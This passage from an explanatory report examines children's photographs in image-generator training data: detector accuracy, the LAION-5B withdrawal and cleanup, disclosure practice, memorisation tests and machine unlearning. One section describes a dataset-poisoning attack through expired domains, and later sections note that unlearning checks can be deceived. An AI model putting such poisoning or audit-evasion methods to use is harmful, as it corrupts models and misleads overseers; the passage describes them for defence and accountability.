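The team then trained models on data from more precise filters, which removed fewer pictures by mistake. On LAION-Face, mothers no longer looked significantly older and women no longer looked significantly more like artworks. On CC3M, the change introduced new side effects, as fewer playgrounds were recognisable and mothers looked more like paintings. More precise detection therefore reduces side effects in some cases but does not reliably prevent them.

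A developer could easily overlook these changes, because the standard measure of image quality, which gives one score for a whole set of images, showed no significant difference in most comparisons.

### Filtering for privacy

A filter that fails to prevent misuse can still protect the privacy of the children whose pictures it removes. To prevent misuse, it would have to remove so many pictures that a model could not learn what a child looks like, and the experiment suggests that even 94% is too few. Privacy has no such threshold, because a model can't memorise Tom's birthday picture if it was never trained on it, even if pictures of millions of other children remain in the data. When Human Rights Watch (2024) reported the Brazilian photographs, it warned that models can reproduce identical copies of training pictures. On the CC3M figures, a 94% detector would remove about 367 million children's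 pictures from Re-LAION-5B and miss 23 million. Removing a picture also removes its caption, whereas blurring leaves the caption in place.

A privacy filter can also target a narrower set of images. Caetano and colleagues told their detector to ignore drawings and children with hidden faces, since these pictures carry little privacy risk. Kireev and colleagues counted both as children because some laws and platform rules do. Their labels do not separate real children from drawn ones, so their benchmark cannot measure what share of identifiable children a detector finds, which is the figure needed to judge a privacy filter.

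A recall of 94% also protects a child less well than it sounds. If a dataset contains ten pictures of the same child and the detector has a 6% chance of missing each one independently, the chance that at least one remains is

1 − 0.94¹⁰ ≈ 46%.

In practice the misses are not independent, because a detector may miss most pictures of a teenager who looks adult but catch nearly all pictures of a toddler. Removing a child's pictures from the training data also does not protect the child from someone who already has photographs of them, since Human Rights Watch notes that a model can make a convincing likeness from a handful of pictures or even one.

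### Consent and the faces of everyone else

No detector can establish whether a person consented. At best it estimates age, which is only a rough guide to who could have consented. A child filter would remove a stock photograph even if the young model and her parents had signed a release, but it would leave in the surgical photographs that Lapine, an adult, had never agreed to make public. It would also miss unconscious adults, the dead and the wedding guest whom nobody asked. Removing all children, whatever their families agreed to, may be sensible, but it doesn't establish consent for anyone who remains.

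For part of the experiment, Creţu and colleagues used public social media photographs of three child actors. They say they believed at the time that publication indicated the child's consent to the photographs being public. They later considered whether they should have bought posed stock photographs instead, and write that ideally they would have asked the child and a parent. They did not publish the photographs or name the children.

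To find children, the software has to examine every picture in the dataset, including those of adults who never agreed to have their age estimated. This is less intrusive than face recognition, and the curator can delete the estimates afterwards. But a curator who uses Rekognition has to send every picture to another company, whereas LLaVA can run on the curator's own machines.

Developers need photographs of children to train and test child detectors, and *Facial Age Estimation* (2025) describes access to large collections as highly restricted. Those restrictions protect children, but they also make it harder to improve the software meant to remove children's images from datasets.

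A list of the pictures a detector has flagged can be used to find pictures of children. The two teams, which overlap, made different decisions about publishing their lists. Kireev and colleagues released links to their 10,000 labelled pictures, arguing that the added risk was marginal because larger public collections of children's photographs already existed. Creţu and colleagues kept their LAION-Face labels private so that people with bad intentions could not use them to check their own detectors. Publishing labels for a full dataset would be much more dangerous, since a column marking every child in Re-LAION-5B would lead to hundreds of millions of pictures. A curator can avoid creating such a list by filtering the dataset before its first release and then deleting the labels along with the flagged entries.

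## What happened to datasets after an audit

When Stanford reported abuse images in LAION-5B, the dataset had been public for 21 months, and an unknown number of people had copied the table, the pictures or both. LAION could therefore no longer delete entries without revealing which ones they were, as a curator can before a dataset's first release. LAION published a dated record of the steps it took, so its clean-up is unusually well documented.

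### From withdrawal to Re-LAION-5B

On 19 December 2023, LAION announced that it was "temporarily taking down" its datasets. After a discussion with Hamburg's data protection commissioner, it added that European law required immediate deletion of the abuse data. 404 Media reported that the withdrawal included the older LAION-400M. Over the next five months, LAION collected hashes of known abuse images and a list of links to children's photographs.

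| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| 20 February 2024 | Thiel describes his finds and sends a first set of hashes |
| 22 February | Internet Watch Foundation sends 1.5 million image hashes |
| 20 March | Canadian Centre for Child Protection sends 14 million |
| 26 March | Internet Watch Foundation sends a longer list of 2.2 million, plus hashes of web addresses |
| 24 April | Thiel sends 3,114 more hashes |
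| 30 May | Human Rights Watch reports links to children's photographs |
| 30 August | LAION releases Re-LAION-5B |

The Internet Watch Foundation's longer list covered more categories of image and raised its matches from 11 to 18, so the result of a clean-up depends partly on which categories the curator asks for. LAION describes the lists as current to July 2024, but the last charity list in its record arrived on 26 March. If no later list arrived, the clean-up missed any images that the charities identified that spring.

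### Hashes made for another purpose

The hashes that LAION compared with these lists dated from early 2023. LAION had computed them to defend against an attack that Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) described in *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*.

When a website's domain name expires, anyone can buy it and put a different picture at an address listed in the index. Carlini and colleagues calculated that an attacker could have controlled 0.01% of LAION-400M for $60. They then replaced 1,000 of the roughly 400 million pictures in their own copy and trained a model on it, which misclassified the targeted images in 60% of cases.

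Their defence was to add a cryptographic hash of each picture to the table. These hashes later let LAION delete rows that matched illegal images without opening a link. Without them, LAION would have had to download the pictures again, which would have put illegal images on its own computers.

LAION also says the hashes will keep unknown pictures out of future downloads, but this works only if users check them, and checking can discard much of a dataset. Carlini and colleagues tested this on Google's CC3M. Of the pictures Google's team had downloaded in 2018, 2.9 million were still online in 2023, but only 1.1 million had the same hash. A strict check would have rejected the other 62%, including any that a website had merely resized.

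### Why a change log is dangerous

Thiel told Hendrix that he had at first hoped finding and removing the illegal links would solve the problem. But curators usually keep these datasets in Git repositories, which store every version and show what changed between them. Removing a few thousand links would create a public log of those links, which people could use to find abuse images. Thiel was not sure that publishing such a list would be legal.

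Deleting the log would not solve this, because anyone who has kept the old table can work out the list:

removed rows = rows in the old version that are missing from the new one.

Thiel concluded that curators would have to change the datasets much more drastically, for example by removing all explicit material or all images of children.

LAION made it impractical to pick out the illegal links by comparing versions of the dataset, because it removed many more rows than it needed to. Besides the matched links and those from Human Rights Watch, it deleted rows for pictures that its classifier had scored as very likely to be unsafe and whose text contained suspicious keywords. This removed about 65 million rows, of which the 2,236 matches with known abuse material make up about one in 29,000. LAION calls the other rows "neutral", although it selected them for probable sexual content.

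A laboratory with an old copy can use the same comparison to clean it, deleting every row that is missing from Re-LAION-5B and any picture stored for that row. The laboratory doesn't have to download the remaining pictures again, and it never learns which deleted rows were illegal.

The method also works on derived datasets if their makers kept the original addresses or image hashes. MONET used LAION's deletions in this way.

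### The two releases

LAION published two versions of the cleaned dataset. Both leave out all the matched links and differ in how much other material LAION removed.

| | Research | Research-safe |
|---|---|---|
| Additional filter | "Unsafe" score above 0.95, plus suspicious keywords | "Unsafe" score above 0.45 |
| Rows removed from LAION-5B | About 65 million (1.1%) | About 176 million (3.0%) |
| Aim | Remove likely abuse material | Also remove most sexual content |

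LAION reports 5.5 billion pairs for Re-LAION-5B, about 323 million fewer than in LAION-5B, but doesn't say which version of Re-LAION-5B it counted. Even if it counted the more strictly filtered version, the filter would leave about 147 million missing pairs unexplained. Researchers who compare old and new results need to know why pairs are missing, though the gap doesn't make the dataset less safe. LAION could publish the reasons and a count for each without identifying any link.

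Both versions are on Hugging Face, a site that hosts datasets and models. The application form gives LAION a record of whom to contact if another audit finds illegal material, which it did not have in 2023. But LAION chose the Apache 2.0 licence, which allows commercial use and redistribution, so an approved applicant may pass the table on to people who never applied.

Thiel praised LAION for significant improvements, according to the American ABC News report on the release, *Child abuse images removed from AI image-generator training source, researchers say*.

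### Who should have heard first

LAION complains that it learned of Stanford's findings from Bloomberg one day before publication, although Stanford had known of them for weeks or months. It argues that researchers should first tell the organisation responsible, as they do with security flaws, so that it can act before more harm occurs. Gizmodo's *An Influential AI Dataset Contains Thousands of Suspected Child Sexual Abuse Images* says LAION withdrew the dataset after receiving an advance copy of the report, but doesn't say who sent it.

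The Stanford Internet Observatory reported the image addresses to NCMEC and the Canadian centre, which could view the pictures and seek their removal from the web. It did not send them to LAION, partly because that would have meant giving a list of illegal images to an organisation with no authority to look at them. The person who first approached Stanford had also already tried and failed to get anyone to act.

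LAION also knew of the risk in general terms. Its lead engineer, Richard Vencu, had written in a chat that LAION had tried to remove links to child sexual abuse material but that there was "no guarantee all of them are out", according to 404 Media's *Massive AI Dataset Back Online After Being ‘Cleaned’ of Child Sexual Abuse* (2024).

LAION's complaint remains unanswered, because Stanford could have withheld the addresses and still told LAION that outside experts had confirmed abuse images in the dataset. LAION withdrew the dataset within about a day of learning of the findings, so it would probably have acted as quickly on an earlier warning.

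Data from Carlini and colleagues can be used to estimate how many downloads an earlier warning could have prevented. They bought expired domains that appeared in several dataset indexes and recorded which computers requested pictures from them. They counted a computer as downloading a dataset only if it requested at least 90% of that dataset's pictures on those domains. By this count, the English part of LAION-5B was downloaded at least seven times a month. Stanford's audit began in September, so a warning could have come at most about three months earlier and prevented roughly 20 full downloads of that part. The true number may be higher, because the method misses anyone who split the download across several machines.

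LAION could not contact everyone who had already downloaded the data, so many of these people could learn of the problem only from a public announcement.

Coordinated disclosure for a dataset like this would need a child-protection organisation as an intermediary. The auditor would send the organisation the web addresses and tell the curator and the host only that matches had been confirmed. The curator would withdraw the index immediately, since that requires no repair, then use the organisation's hashes to clean it. The auditor could publish a few days later, with instructions for people who hold copies.

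Disclosure is easier when the findings contain nothing illegal. Carlini and colleagues told the curators of all ten datasets they studied about the attack, and six of the datasets now come with hashes. Human Rights Watch could send its links directly to LAION. According to LAION's record, it did so on 30 May 2024, shortly before the report on Brazilian children came out.

### What the withdrawal did not reach

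At seven downloads a month, people would have made about 150 full copies of the English part of LAION-5B in the 21 months before its withdrawal. Many others took only a subset. Carlini and colleagues found that people rarely downloaded the largest indexes whole and mostly used them as a source for smaller datasets, such as LAION-Aesthetics. LAION urged everyone with a copy to delete or clean it but could not check whether they did.

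LAION says it also took down all known derived datasets. But in *Is this pre or post the stanford report for CSAM?*, the Hugging Face user mattmdjaga asked about a version that was still online after the report. A LAION member replied that a filter for sexual content had cleaned it as far as possible, and that LAION probably did not have all of NCMEC's hashes. At least one derived dataset had therefore stayed up without a full check against known abuse images.

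Removing links from a dataset also leaves the images on the web. LAION called it worrying that about a thousand known abuse images were still online more than a year after it had collected the links. Thiel told Hendrix that many platforms check images only at upload, so they miss those posted before the checks began and those added to a list of known images after they were posted. He recommended that platforms scan their older content again.

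Models trained on old copies of the datasets also stayed in circulation. ABC News reported that the company Runway did not remove an early version of Stable Diffusion from Hugging Face until August 2024.

### Face datasets that outlived their withdrawal

Earlier datasets had also been withdrawn. Researchers at Duke University built DukeMTMC from footage that eight cameras recorded on campus in 2014 without the consent of the people filmed. It went offline on 2 June 2019 after press coverage, according to *Data and its (dis)contents* (2020). Microsoft removed MS-Celeb-1M, a face recognition dataset, the same month. *Investigating the Impact of Inclusion in Face Recognition Training Data* (2020) reports that the company told the Financial Times the research challenge was over. A third dataset, Tiny Images, was withdrawn by its creators after an audit by Prabhu and Birhane.

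Peng, Mathur and Narayanan examined all three datasets in 2021. *Automating Ambiguity* (2022) summarises their finding that DukeMTMC and MS-Celeb-1M were still widely available through file-sharing sites and derived datasets. Published papers had used the datasets hundreds of times, months after their withdrawal.

MS-Celeb-1M remained available and in use. *An Ethical Highlighter for People-Centric Dataset Creation* (2020) found that people were still downloading it from Academic Torrents, a site for sharing research data. A group at Imperial College London offered a cleaned version as training data for a face recognition competition in 2019. *Investigating the Impact of Inclusion in Face Recognition Training Data* used the cleaned version in research on possible harms to the people shown, studying how being in the training data affects whether a system can identify someone.

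Derived datasets can also lose the warnings attached to the original, as *State of AI Ethics Report (Volume 6, February 2022)* (2022) points out. A student who downloads one may not know that the creators of the original withdrew it.

There is some evidence that use declined later. *An investigation of licensing of datasets for machine learning* (2023) found four projects on the code-sharing site GitHub using MS-Celeb-1M in December 2022, compared with 21 in an earlier study. But the new count probably missed some projects, because a direct search of GitHub found none and the four turned up only through Google. Neither count covers private projects.

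Link indexes should lose pictures faster than these collections of stored pictures, because their links stop working, though this doesn't affect copies that someone has already downloaded. Carlini and colleagues still recorded at least 15 full downloads a month of what remained of PubFig, a face index from 2010.

### NudeNet and CommonPool

Academic Torrents also distributed NudeNet. It removed the abuse images after the notice from the Canadian Centre for Child Protection, but by then it had hosted the dataset for about six years. Users of a torrent site download files from one another, so removing a listing stops new people from finding the files there but doesn't delete copies people already have.

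Nobody appears to have withdrawn CommonPool or released a cleaned version. The revised 2026 paper by Hong and colleagues still describes it as hosted on Hugging Face, and other researchers were downloading pictures through DataComp links as late as April 2026. The outcome probably differed from LAION-5B's because Stanford found images there that are a crime to possess, while Hong and colleagues found personal data, whose legal status is less clear.

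CommonPool's table already contains image hashes, so its curators could still check it for known abuse images, as LAION did. They would need a charity's list of hashes of the same type.

Deletions from CommonPool would carry over to derived datasets that list only row identifiers, but not to those that copy the rows. For *Recap-DataComp-1B*, lodestones copied a complete recaptioned dataset from another Hugging Face account, so the copy would still contain any row that the original account later deleted. Apple's *DataComp-12M* lists only the identifiers of the rows it selects, and a user needs the DataComp tables to find the pictures. If the curators deleted Tom's row from those tables, his identifier in Apple's list would no longer lead new users to his picture.

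### How to withdraw a dataset

*Benchmark Data Repositories for Better Benchmarking* (2024) recommends that every dataset have a named contact and documented versions. Creators who withdraw a dataset should file a standard report that gives their reasons and explains what users should do next. The repository should keep a page with the withdrawal notice at the dataset's DOI, the permanent identifier that papers cite, so that readers who follow an old citation find it.

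It also recommends keeping the original metadata on that page. This would be a mistake for an index that links to illegal images, because the metadata includes those links. The notice should instead give dates, filtering rules and the number of rows removed for each reason.

Some datasets have no curator who still answers messages. In such cases, *Deprecating Benchmarks* (2025) proposes that government agencies, industry groups or public-interest organisations should be able to assess the dataset, report the problem and notify users. They could also publish lists of datasets that people should no longer use. The proposal concerns test sets for AI models, but it would suit NudeNet, where a charity had to approach the site distributing it. Someone would have to pay for this work, and *State of AI Ethics Report (Volume 6, February 2022)* suggests that funding and academic recognition may not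 be easy to get.

"LAION-5B" in a paper could mean the 2022 table, either of the cleaned versions, or a subset. If papers gave a stable version number and the download date, readers could tell whether a model's developers had used the withdrawn data.

Cleaned datasets also go out of date. LAION cleaned Re-LAION-5B using the hashes it received in 2024, and child-protection organisations have added more since. A curator could make access expire after a year and renew it only after matching the dataset against current lists. Expiry would give people who hold old copies a regular reason to update, though it would not erase those copies.

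Hosts can block new uploads of withdrawn versions, much as platforms block known abuse images. Hosts would have to compare the rows of each upload with those of the withdrawn table, because changing one row changes the hash of the whole file. This could stop copies on large sites such as Hugging Face, though not on file-sharing networks. The Canadian Centre for Child Protection also wants distributors to give users a way to report abusive content.

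### Opt-out registers

Hugging Face works with Spawning AI, an opt-out service that lets people search a dataset for their personal information and remove it. Hong and colleagues doubt that this amounts to meaningful consent, because people must first know that their pictures might be there and then search for them themselves.

Suppose Tom's mother learns in 2026 that his birthday photograph may be in a training dataset. She would have to find it among billions of entries and then look for copies from other websites. She would also have to contact LAION, the CommonPool team, the makers of derived datasets and every developer who downloaded the picture. Hong and colleagues point out that no tool tracks who has used a dataset, so she couldn't make a complete list of people to ask.

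LAION's public search page used to make the first step easier, but it is no longer accessible, and people need technical skill to run the search code themselves. Such a page also helps people find pictures of somebody else.

A register that stores web addresses misses copies of a picture on other sites, and one that stores cryptographic hashes misses resized copies. Perceptual hashes catch more copies, but only of pictures that the person already has. Face recognition could also find pictures the person doesn't know about, but it would require scanning the faces of everyone in the dataset.

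It would be fairer for the curator to do most of the work. A mother could submit one photograph, and the curator could use the dataset's embeddings to find similar entries and delete the copies. If the curator published these deletions together with many others, anyone holding an old copy of the dataset could apply them without learning who had asked. An opt-out would still not protect a child whose parents never hear of it, so a curator who knows that a picture shows an identifiable child should delete it without waiting for a request.

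### The cost to research

Withdrawing a dataset also makes it harder to study. Birhane and colleagues opposed retracting LAION-400M despite what they had found in it, and preferred a more restrictive licence. They argued that closing a dataset after an audit does little to fix the underlying problems and can leave outside researchers without access.

For eight months after LAION withdrew LAION-5B, new researchers could not get an official copy to check earlier results. The lasting loss is smaller, since Re-LAION-5B has about 5.5% fewer rows than the original. For most studies, dead links are a bigger obstacle to repeating an experiment than LAION's deletions. In CommonPool, which nobody had cleaned, 21.4% of links failed within about two years.

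Some studies need the deleted rows. Thiel told Hendrix that researchers still had to examine how the material in LAION-5B had affected Stable Diffusion 1.5, and his report includes advice for people who need to keep copies. An organisation that may legally hold the original dataset could keep it in a secure archive. Researchers could send their programs to the archive and receive only counts, much as Stanford got matches from Microsoft's service without downloading the pictures.

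## Experiments on removing a photograph from a trained model

Deleting Tom's birthday picture from a dataset does not change a model that a company has already trained on it. Removing the picture from the model too could benefit Tom, depending on whether the model can reproduce it, whether it adds to what the model can do, and whether using it wronged him regardless of what the model does. Researchers can test reproduction directly and estimate how much a picture adds. Experiments cannot establish whether the use was wrong, but the results show whether a remedy would end the use or only hide it.

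### How researchers measure copying

Most of the experiments concern diffusion models, the type of image generator that includes Stable Diffusion. During training, software mixes a picture *x* with random noise *ε*:

noisy picture = √*a* × *x* + √(1 − *a*) × *ε*

The number *a* varies between 1, which leaves the picture clean, and 0, which leaves only noise. The model has to predict the noise from the mixture and the caption. To make a new picture, the software starts from pure noise and uses the model to remove it in steps, guided by the user's prompt.

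A caption usually fits many different pictures, so the model learns what they have in common. If the same caption keeps appearing with the same picture, the model may predict the noise best by storing that picture, which is called memorisation.

Nasr, Hayes and colleagues (2023), in *Extracting Training Data from Diffusion Models*, carried out the best-known test for it. They measured the distance between a generated picture *g* and a training picture *x*, where *d* is the number of values that make up each picture:

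distance(*g*, *x*) = √( Σ (*g*ᵢ − *x*ᵢ)² ÷ *d* )

The distance between two pictures ranges from 0, if they are identical, to 1. The team counted a training picture as extracted if a generated picture was within 0.15 of it. For comparison, saving a picture as a medium-quality JPEG changes it by about 0.02.

This definition covers only near-copies. Stable Diffusion can produce a recognisable picture of Barack Obama that is not close to any training picture. The team did not count such likenesses but noted that they can also harm privacy.

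The team started from the 350,000 most duplicated pictures among the 160 million used to train Stable Diffusion, and generated 500 images from each caption, 175 million in all. A model that has not memorised a picture should produce something different each time, so the team looked for captions where at least ten of the 500 images were nearly identical, and compared those images with the training data. The team found 94 extracted pictures this way and identified more near-copies by eye, bringing the total to 109. In 58% of them, the main subject was a recognisable person.

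Only about one caption in 3,700 produced a copy that met the distance test, even though the team had chosen the captions most likely to do so. The team then tried pictures unlike the rest of the training data, because models sometimes memorise these after seeing them once. It extracted none of 10,000 such pictures from Stable Diffusion and three of 500 from Google's Imagen. Each of the three had appeared only once in the training data. The team attributes the difference to Imagen's larger size, longer training and smaller dataset.

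A result of none in 10,000 is still compatible, at 95% confidence, with a rate of up to about three in 10,000, which is up to about 48,000 pictures in a training set of 160 million. The true number is probably much lower, because the team picked pictures it expected to be unusually exposed.

### Newer tests and their error rates

These early counts had no error rate, because nobody had measured how often an unmemorised picture would pass the same test by chance. Majhi and Bagchi (2026), in *The Null Is the Hard Part*, compare each suspect picture with *N* control pictures that the model has not memorised, using images generated in the same way. If *m* of the controls score at least as high as the suspect, the probability of such a score by chance is

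*p* = (1 + *m*) ÷ (*N* + 1).

The test certified 36 of the 61 pictures that a benchmark lists as memorised by Stable Diffusion 1.4, under a rule that allows at most 5% false discoveries on average. A version that also detects occasional copying certified 46. Some of the others may still be memorised, since failing the test does not show that a picture is absent from the model.

Majhi and Bagchi also trained small models on different-sized collections of 32-by-32-pixel pictures and generated 500 pictures from each model.

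| Pictures in the training set | Copies among 500 generated pictures |
|---|---|
| 100 | 483 |
| 200 | 401 |
| 500 | 103 |
| 1,000 | 2 |
| 2,000 | 0 |
| 50,000 | 0 |

The model trained on 1,000 pictures copied very few of them, but training it three times as long raised the number of copies from 2 to 24. The counts of zero also don't rule out rare copying. Nasr and colleagues generated about a million pictures from 16 models, each trained on half of the same 50,000-picture collection, and extracted 1,280 different training pictures. At roughly that rate, a sample of 500 could easily contain no copies.

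### Duplicates and captions

Nasr and colleagues mostly extracted pictures with at least 100 near-duplicates in the training data. A hundred copies among 160 million pictures is less than one in a million, so a model can memorise a picture whose copies make up almost none of the dataset. *A Reproducible Extraction of Training Images from Diffusion Models* (2023) reports that almost a third of LAION-2B, the English part of LAION-5B, consists of near-duplicates, including about 500 million exact copies.

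Developers can remove duplicate pictures before training, as the Stable Diffusion 2.0 developers did with a perceptual hash. *Scaling Rectified Flow Transformers for High-Resolution Image Synthesis* (2024), the paper on Stable Diffusion 3, compares small test models trained with and without near-duplicates. Removing the near-duplicates cut the number of potentially memorised pictures to a fifth. This protects people without anyone having to identify them or request removal, although one copy of each picture stays in the data.

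Removing duplicates most helps people whose pictures circulate widely, such as public figures, patients whose photographs many news sites have reprinted, and abuse victims whose images people have traded for years. It would make little difference to Tom, because his picture probably appears once or twice.

*Cyclic Denoising Reveals Ultrastable Memories in Diffusion Models* (2026) summarises earlier work which found that captions matter about as much as duplicates. Copying is common in models that take text prompts and much rarer in models that do not. A caption unique to one picture can work as a label for it. "Tom blowing out the candles on his sixth birthday" resembles thousands of other birthday captions, but the caption of the picture from Perth, with two boys' full names and their preschool, resembles hardly any. The captions that reveal most about a child may therefore be the most likely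 to bring the picture back, though none of these experiments tested children's captions. Machine-written captions would weaken that connection if they left out the names.

### LAION's claim about verbatim copies

In its reply to Human Rights Watch about the Brazilian children, LAION disputed that models trained on LAION-5B could reproduce personal data verbatim. Evidence that they could had been public for more than a year. When Nasr and colleagues typed "Ann Graham Lotz" into Stable Diffusion, a model trained on LAION data, it produced a near-copy of her Wikipedia profile photograph. The distance from the original was 0.031, not much more than saving the picture as a JPEG would cause. LAION's statement is correct only if "verbatim" means an identical file.

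Human Rights Watch, by contrast, overstated the risk. It called models "notorious for leaking private information" and listed medical records among what they can reproduce. The pictures that Nasr and colleagues extracted from Stable Diffusion were all heavily duplicated, and none of these experiments tested the 360 photographs that Han found. Many of those photographs came from family blogs and videos with few views, so most of them probably have few copies. LAION is therefore likely to be right about most of the children whose pictures prompted the dispute, but wrong about its dataset as a whole.

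### Faces that a model knows by name

A model can also reproduce a person's face without copying any particular photograph. Verma, Rassin and colleagues (2024), in *How Many Van Goghs Does It Take to Van Gogh?*, estimated how many training pictures this takes. They chose 400 celebrities and 400 politicians, counted each person's pictures in LAION's data, and generated 1,000 images of each. Then they looked for the count at which the generated faces began to resemble the real ones.

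For Stable Diffusion 1.1 and 1.5, the threshold for imitation was 234 pictures for politicians and 364 for celebrities. For version 2.1, it was 369 for politicians and 527 for celebrities. The threshold was probably lower for politicians because more of their pictures showed them alone. The data included 706 pictures of Cacee Cobb, but she was alone in only six, and the model imitated her poorly.

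The thresholds depend on counting everyone's pictures correctly. The model imitated the actor Thandiwe Newton well, although only 172 pictures appeared under that name. The researchers then found 12,177 more under "Thandie Newton". They also compared people who had different numbers of pictures, because training a series of models on increasing numbers of pictures of one person would have cost about $10 million.

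*NAMESAKES* (Alper, Varadarajan and colleagues, 2026) tested two versions each of Stable Diffusion XL and FLUX.1 on the names of 1,269 people with Wikipedia pages, and on a similar invented name for each, such as "Jolie Fuster" for Jodie Foster. A model tends to generate the same face every time for a name it learned in training, whereas the face changes each time for an unfamiliar name. People can therefore test their own names without uploading a photograph.

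The researchers used this and a comparison with faces generated for other names to tell real names from invented ones. With one version of Stable Diffusion XL, they were right in over 90% of cases for the more famous half of the list. For the least famous tenth, they did little better than guessing with any of the four models. Even those people are well known enough to be on Wikipedia, so Tom's name alone is very unlikely to produce his face. The test can show that the model has not connected his name with a particular face, but not that his picture was absent from the training data.

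These results apply to models as their developers first trained them, not to models that someone has since trained on a person's photographs.

### One picture among billions

If a model can't reproduce Tom's picture, the picture may still have helped it learn what birthday parties look like. Covert, Ji and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for the Value of Individual Data Points in Machine Learning*, measured such contributions by training small classifiers with and without particular examples. An example's average contribution to accuracy in a dataset of *k* examples was approximately

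*c* ÷ *k*^*α*,

where *c* and *α* depend on the example, and *α* was often between 1 and 1.5. If the rule held for large models, growing a dataset from a thousand examples to a billion would make each contribution at least a million times smaller. The researchers did not test image generators or datasets of that size, so this gives only a rough idea.

Dai and Gifford (2024), in *Ablation Based Counterfactuals*, generated a picture with a diffusion model, removed the influence of one source of training data, and generated the picture again from the same starting noise. The result often changed visibly when the training set had a few hundred pictures, but it changed less with larger sets, and they estimate that the difference would be imperceptible with 100 million. Removing a training picture that closely resembled the generated one sometimes had no visible effect. A resemblance between an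 output and someone's photograph is therefore weak evidence that the photograph caused the output, unless the output is a near-copy.

The effect of a whole class of pictures does not shrink in this way. If *α* is 1, making a dataset ten times larger cuts the contribution of each child's picture to a tenth, but the dataset then contains ten times as many pictures of children, so their total contribution stays the same. Real contributions do not simply add up, but the calculation explains why a model can learn to draw children without depending on any one child. Removing one picture at a family's request does not affect that ability, while filtering the class before training can weaken it.

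Thiel told Hendrix about at least five recent cases in which people had made sexual images of schoolchildren, apparently using models derived from Stable Diffusion. Removing those children's pictures from the original training data would probably not have prevented this, because the people responsible could supply photographs themselves.

### What unlearning means and what it costs

*Critic-Guided Reinforcement Unlearning in Text-to-Image Diffusion* (2026) gives the usual definition of machine unlearning. Suppose a developer has trained a model on a dataset *D* and wants to remove a set of pictures *F*. The developer must produce a new model that behaves as if its training data had been

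*D* \ *F*, meaning everything in *D* except *F*.

The surest method is to delete the pictures and train again from scratch. Researchers treat this as the standard for judging all other methods.

Removal takes less computation if the developer plans for it before training. The developer divides the data into parts, trains a separate model on each, and averages their predictions. To remove a picture, the developer retrains only the model that was trained on it. Bogen, Cooper and colleagues (2024), in *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think*, point out that developers cannot apply this method to a model already trained in the ordinary way.

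Approximate methods instead adjust the existing model with a short period of extra training. Suppose that the original training run used 12.8 billion examples, like the largest standard run in DataComp, and that each step of extra training uses 128. The cost of removing Tom's picture would then be:

| Method | Examples processed |
|---|---|
| Retrain from scratch | 12.8 billion |
| Retrain one of 20 equal parts | 640 million |
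| Adjust the model in 60 steps | 7,680 |

The 60-step figure comes from an experiment on celebrity faces in *Data Unlearning in Diffusion Models* (Alberti, Hasanaliyev and colleagues, 2025). Adjusting the model for 60 steps takes less than a millionth of the computation needed to retrain it, which is why most research concerns approximate methods.

Dividing the data saves less retraining when many people ask for their pictures to be removed. Twenty pictures spread at random over the 20 parts would fall into about 13 of them, so the developer would have to repeat nearly two thirds of the training. The 360 photographs that Human Rights Watch reported would almost certainly affect all 20 parts. Even a single picture would require retraining several parts if each contained a copy.

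Dai and Gifford's design removes a picture without retraining. They train several models on overlapping halves of the data and assign each picture to a different combination of models. To remove a picture, they switch off every model that used it. 36 models would be enough to give each picture in LAION-5B its own combination. But each removal switches off about half of the models still running, so after five unrelated requests only about one would be left. The design is therefore more useful for studying what a picture contributed than for handling removal requests. *What If This Source Had Never Been Used?* (2026) also notes that the remaining group has fewer models than a group retrained without the picture would have.

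Erasing a concept is a different task, in which the developer trains the model to stop drawing something it can draw on request, such as nudity or a painter's style. This could work for a celebrity whose name reliably produces a likeness, but it would not work for Tom because the model has no concept of him to erase.

### How well forgetting holds

Alberti and colleagues tested several methods of removing a face from a model trained on 30,000 celebrity photographs. They tried the methods on six faces, one at a time. To measure the result, they added noise to the face, had the model remove the noise, and scored how closely the output resembled the original. They also scored the overall quality of the model's pictures.

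| Method | Similarity to the removed face (lower is better) | Quality score (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| No change | 0.87 | 30.3 |
| More training on the other pictures | 0.87 | 19.6 |
| Training away from the face | 0.02 | 334.3 |
| The team's combined method | 0.36 | 25.1 |

Further training on the other faces did not weaken the model's memory of the target face, and training the model away from that face ruined its pictures. Combining the two methods cut the similarity to the target face by more than half and preserved picture quality. On Stable Diffusion, the combined method reduced memorisation for almost 90% of the prompts tested. *ReTrack* (Shi, Jin and colleagues, 2025) reports a better balance between forgetting and quality with a later method, which steers the model toward pictures similar to the removed one.

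Alberti and colleagues did not compare their results with those of a model retrained without the face, even though that is the standard they name. A retrained model might also score 0.36, because other faces resemble the missing one, or it might score much lower. The experiment therefore shows that the model became worse at restoring the face, but not how much of the face's influence remained.

Further training can also weaken or partly reverse the erasure of a concept from a model. Li, Xiong and colleagues (2026), in *Erased but Recoverable*, found this when users trained such models for ordinary purposes, such as drawing a particular subject or style. *Projected Gradient Unlearning for Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2026) reports that it happens even if the new training data are unrelated to the erased concept. Both papers propose defences, but a developer cannot make people who have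 downloaded its model use them. A company that keeps its model on its own servers can at least repeat the tests after every update.

A developer's claim to have removed a photograph is also hard to check. *Towards Reliable Forgetting* (2025) divides verification methods into those that examine what a model produces and those that examine its internal numbers. People outside the company can usually check only what the model produces. Zhou, Zhu and Liu (2026), in *Rethinking the Verification of Machine Unlearning*, found that a developer could deceive such checks in about 97% of tests. When they compared the model's internal numbers before and after the supposed removal, they were right in 95% to 99% of cases. An auditor would need access to both versions of the model to make that comparison, and a family is unlikely to get it.

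Checking the model's outputs would be almost useless for Tom, even if the company were honest. If the model could not reproduce his picture before the removal, it would pass the check both before and after.

### Filters, withdrawn models and cleaner data

A company can stop a model from showing certain pictures without changing what the model has stored. An output filter compares each new image with a list of protected ones and blocks close matches. *You Don't Need All That Attention* (Zhao, Triantafillou and Triantafillou, 2026) proposes a method that steers the model away from a memorised picture while it is generating an image. Majhi and Bagchi tested three other safeguards on the 36 pictures they had certified as memorised. Random changes to the prompt hid about two thirds of them, adjusting how the model weighs the words hid five sixths, and optimising the prompt's numerical form hid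 all 36.

These safeguards act quickly and can protect someone whose picture a model would otherwise reproduce, but they leave the picture's influence in the model. A filter also needs a description or fingerprint of what it blocks, so a company that filters out a patient's photograph must keep some record of that photograph. People who run a downloaded model on their own computers can leave the filter out.

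Bogen and colleagues also stress that removing data does not guarantee that a model's outputs will change. They cite a model that can generate Mickey Mouse even though its only training pictures of him were personal photographs, not the studio's own images. A retrained model might likewise produce a boy who looks like Tom, because it has learned from pictures of many similar boys. The likeness would be coincidental, not a copy of his photograph, though someone who knew him might not see the difference.

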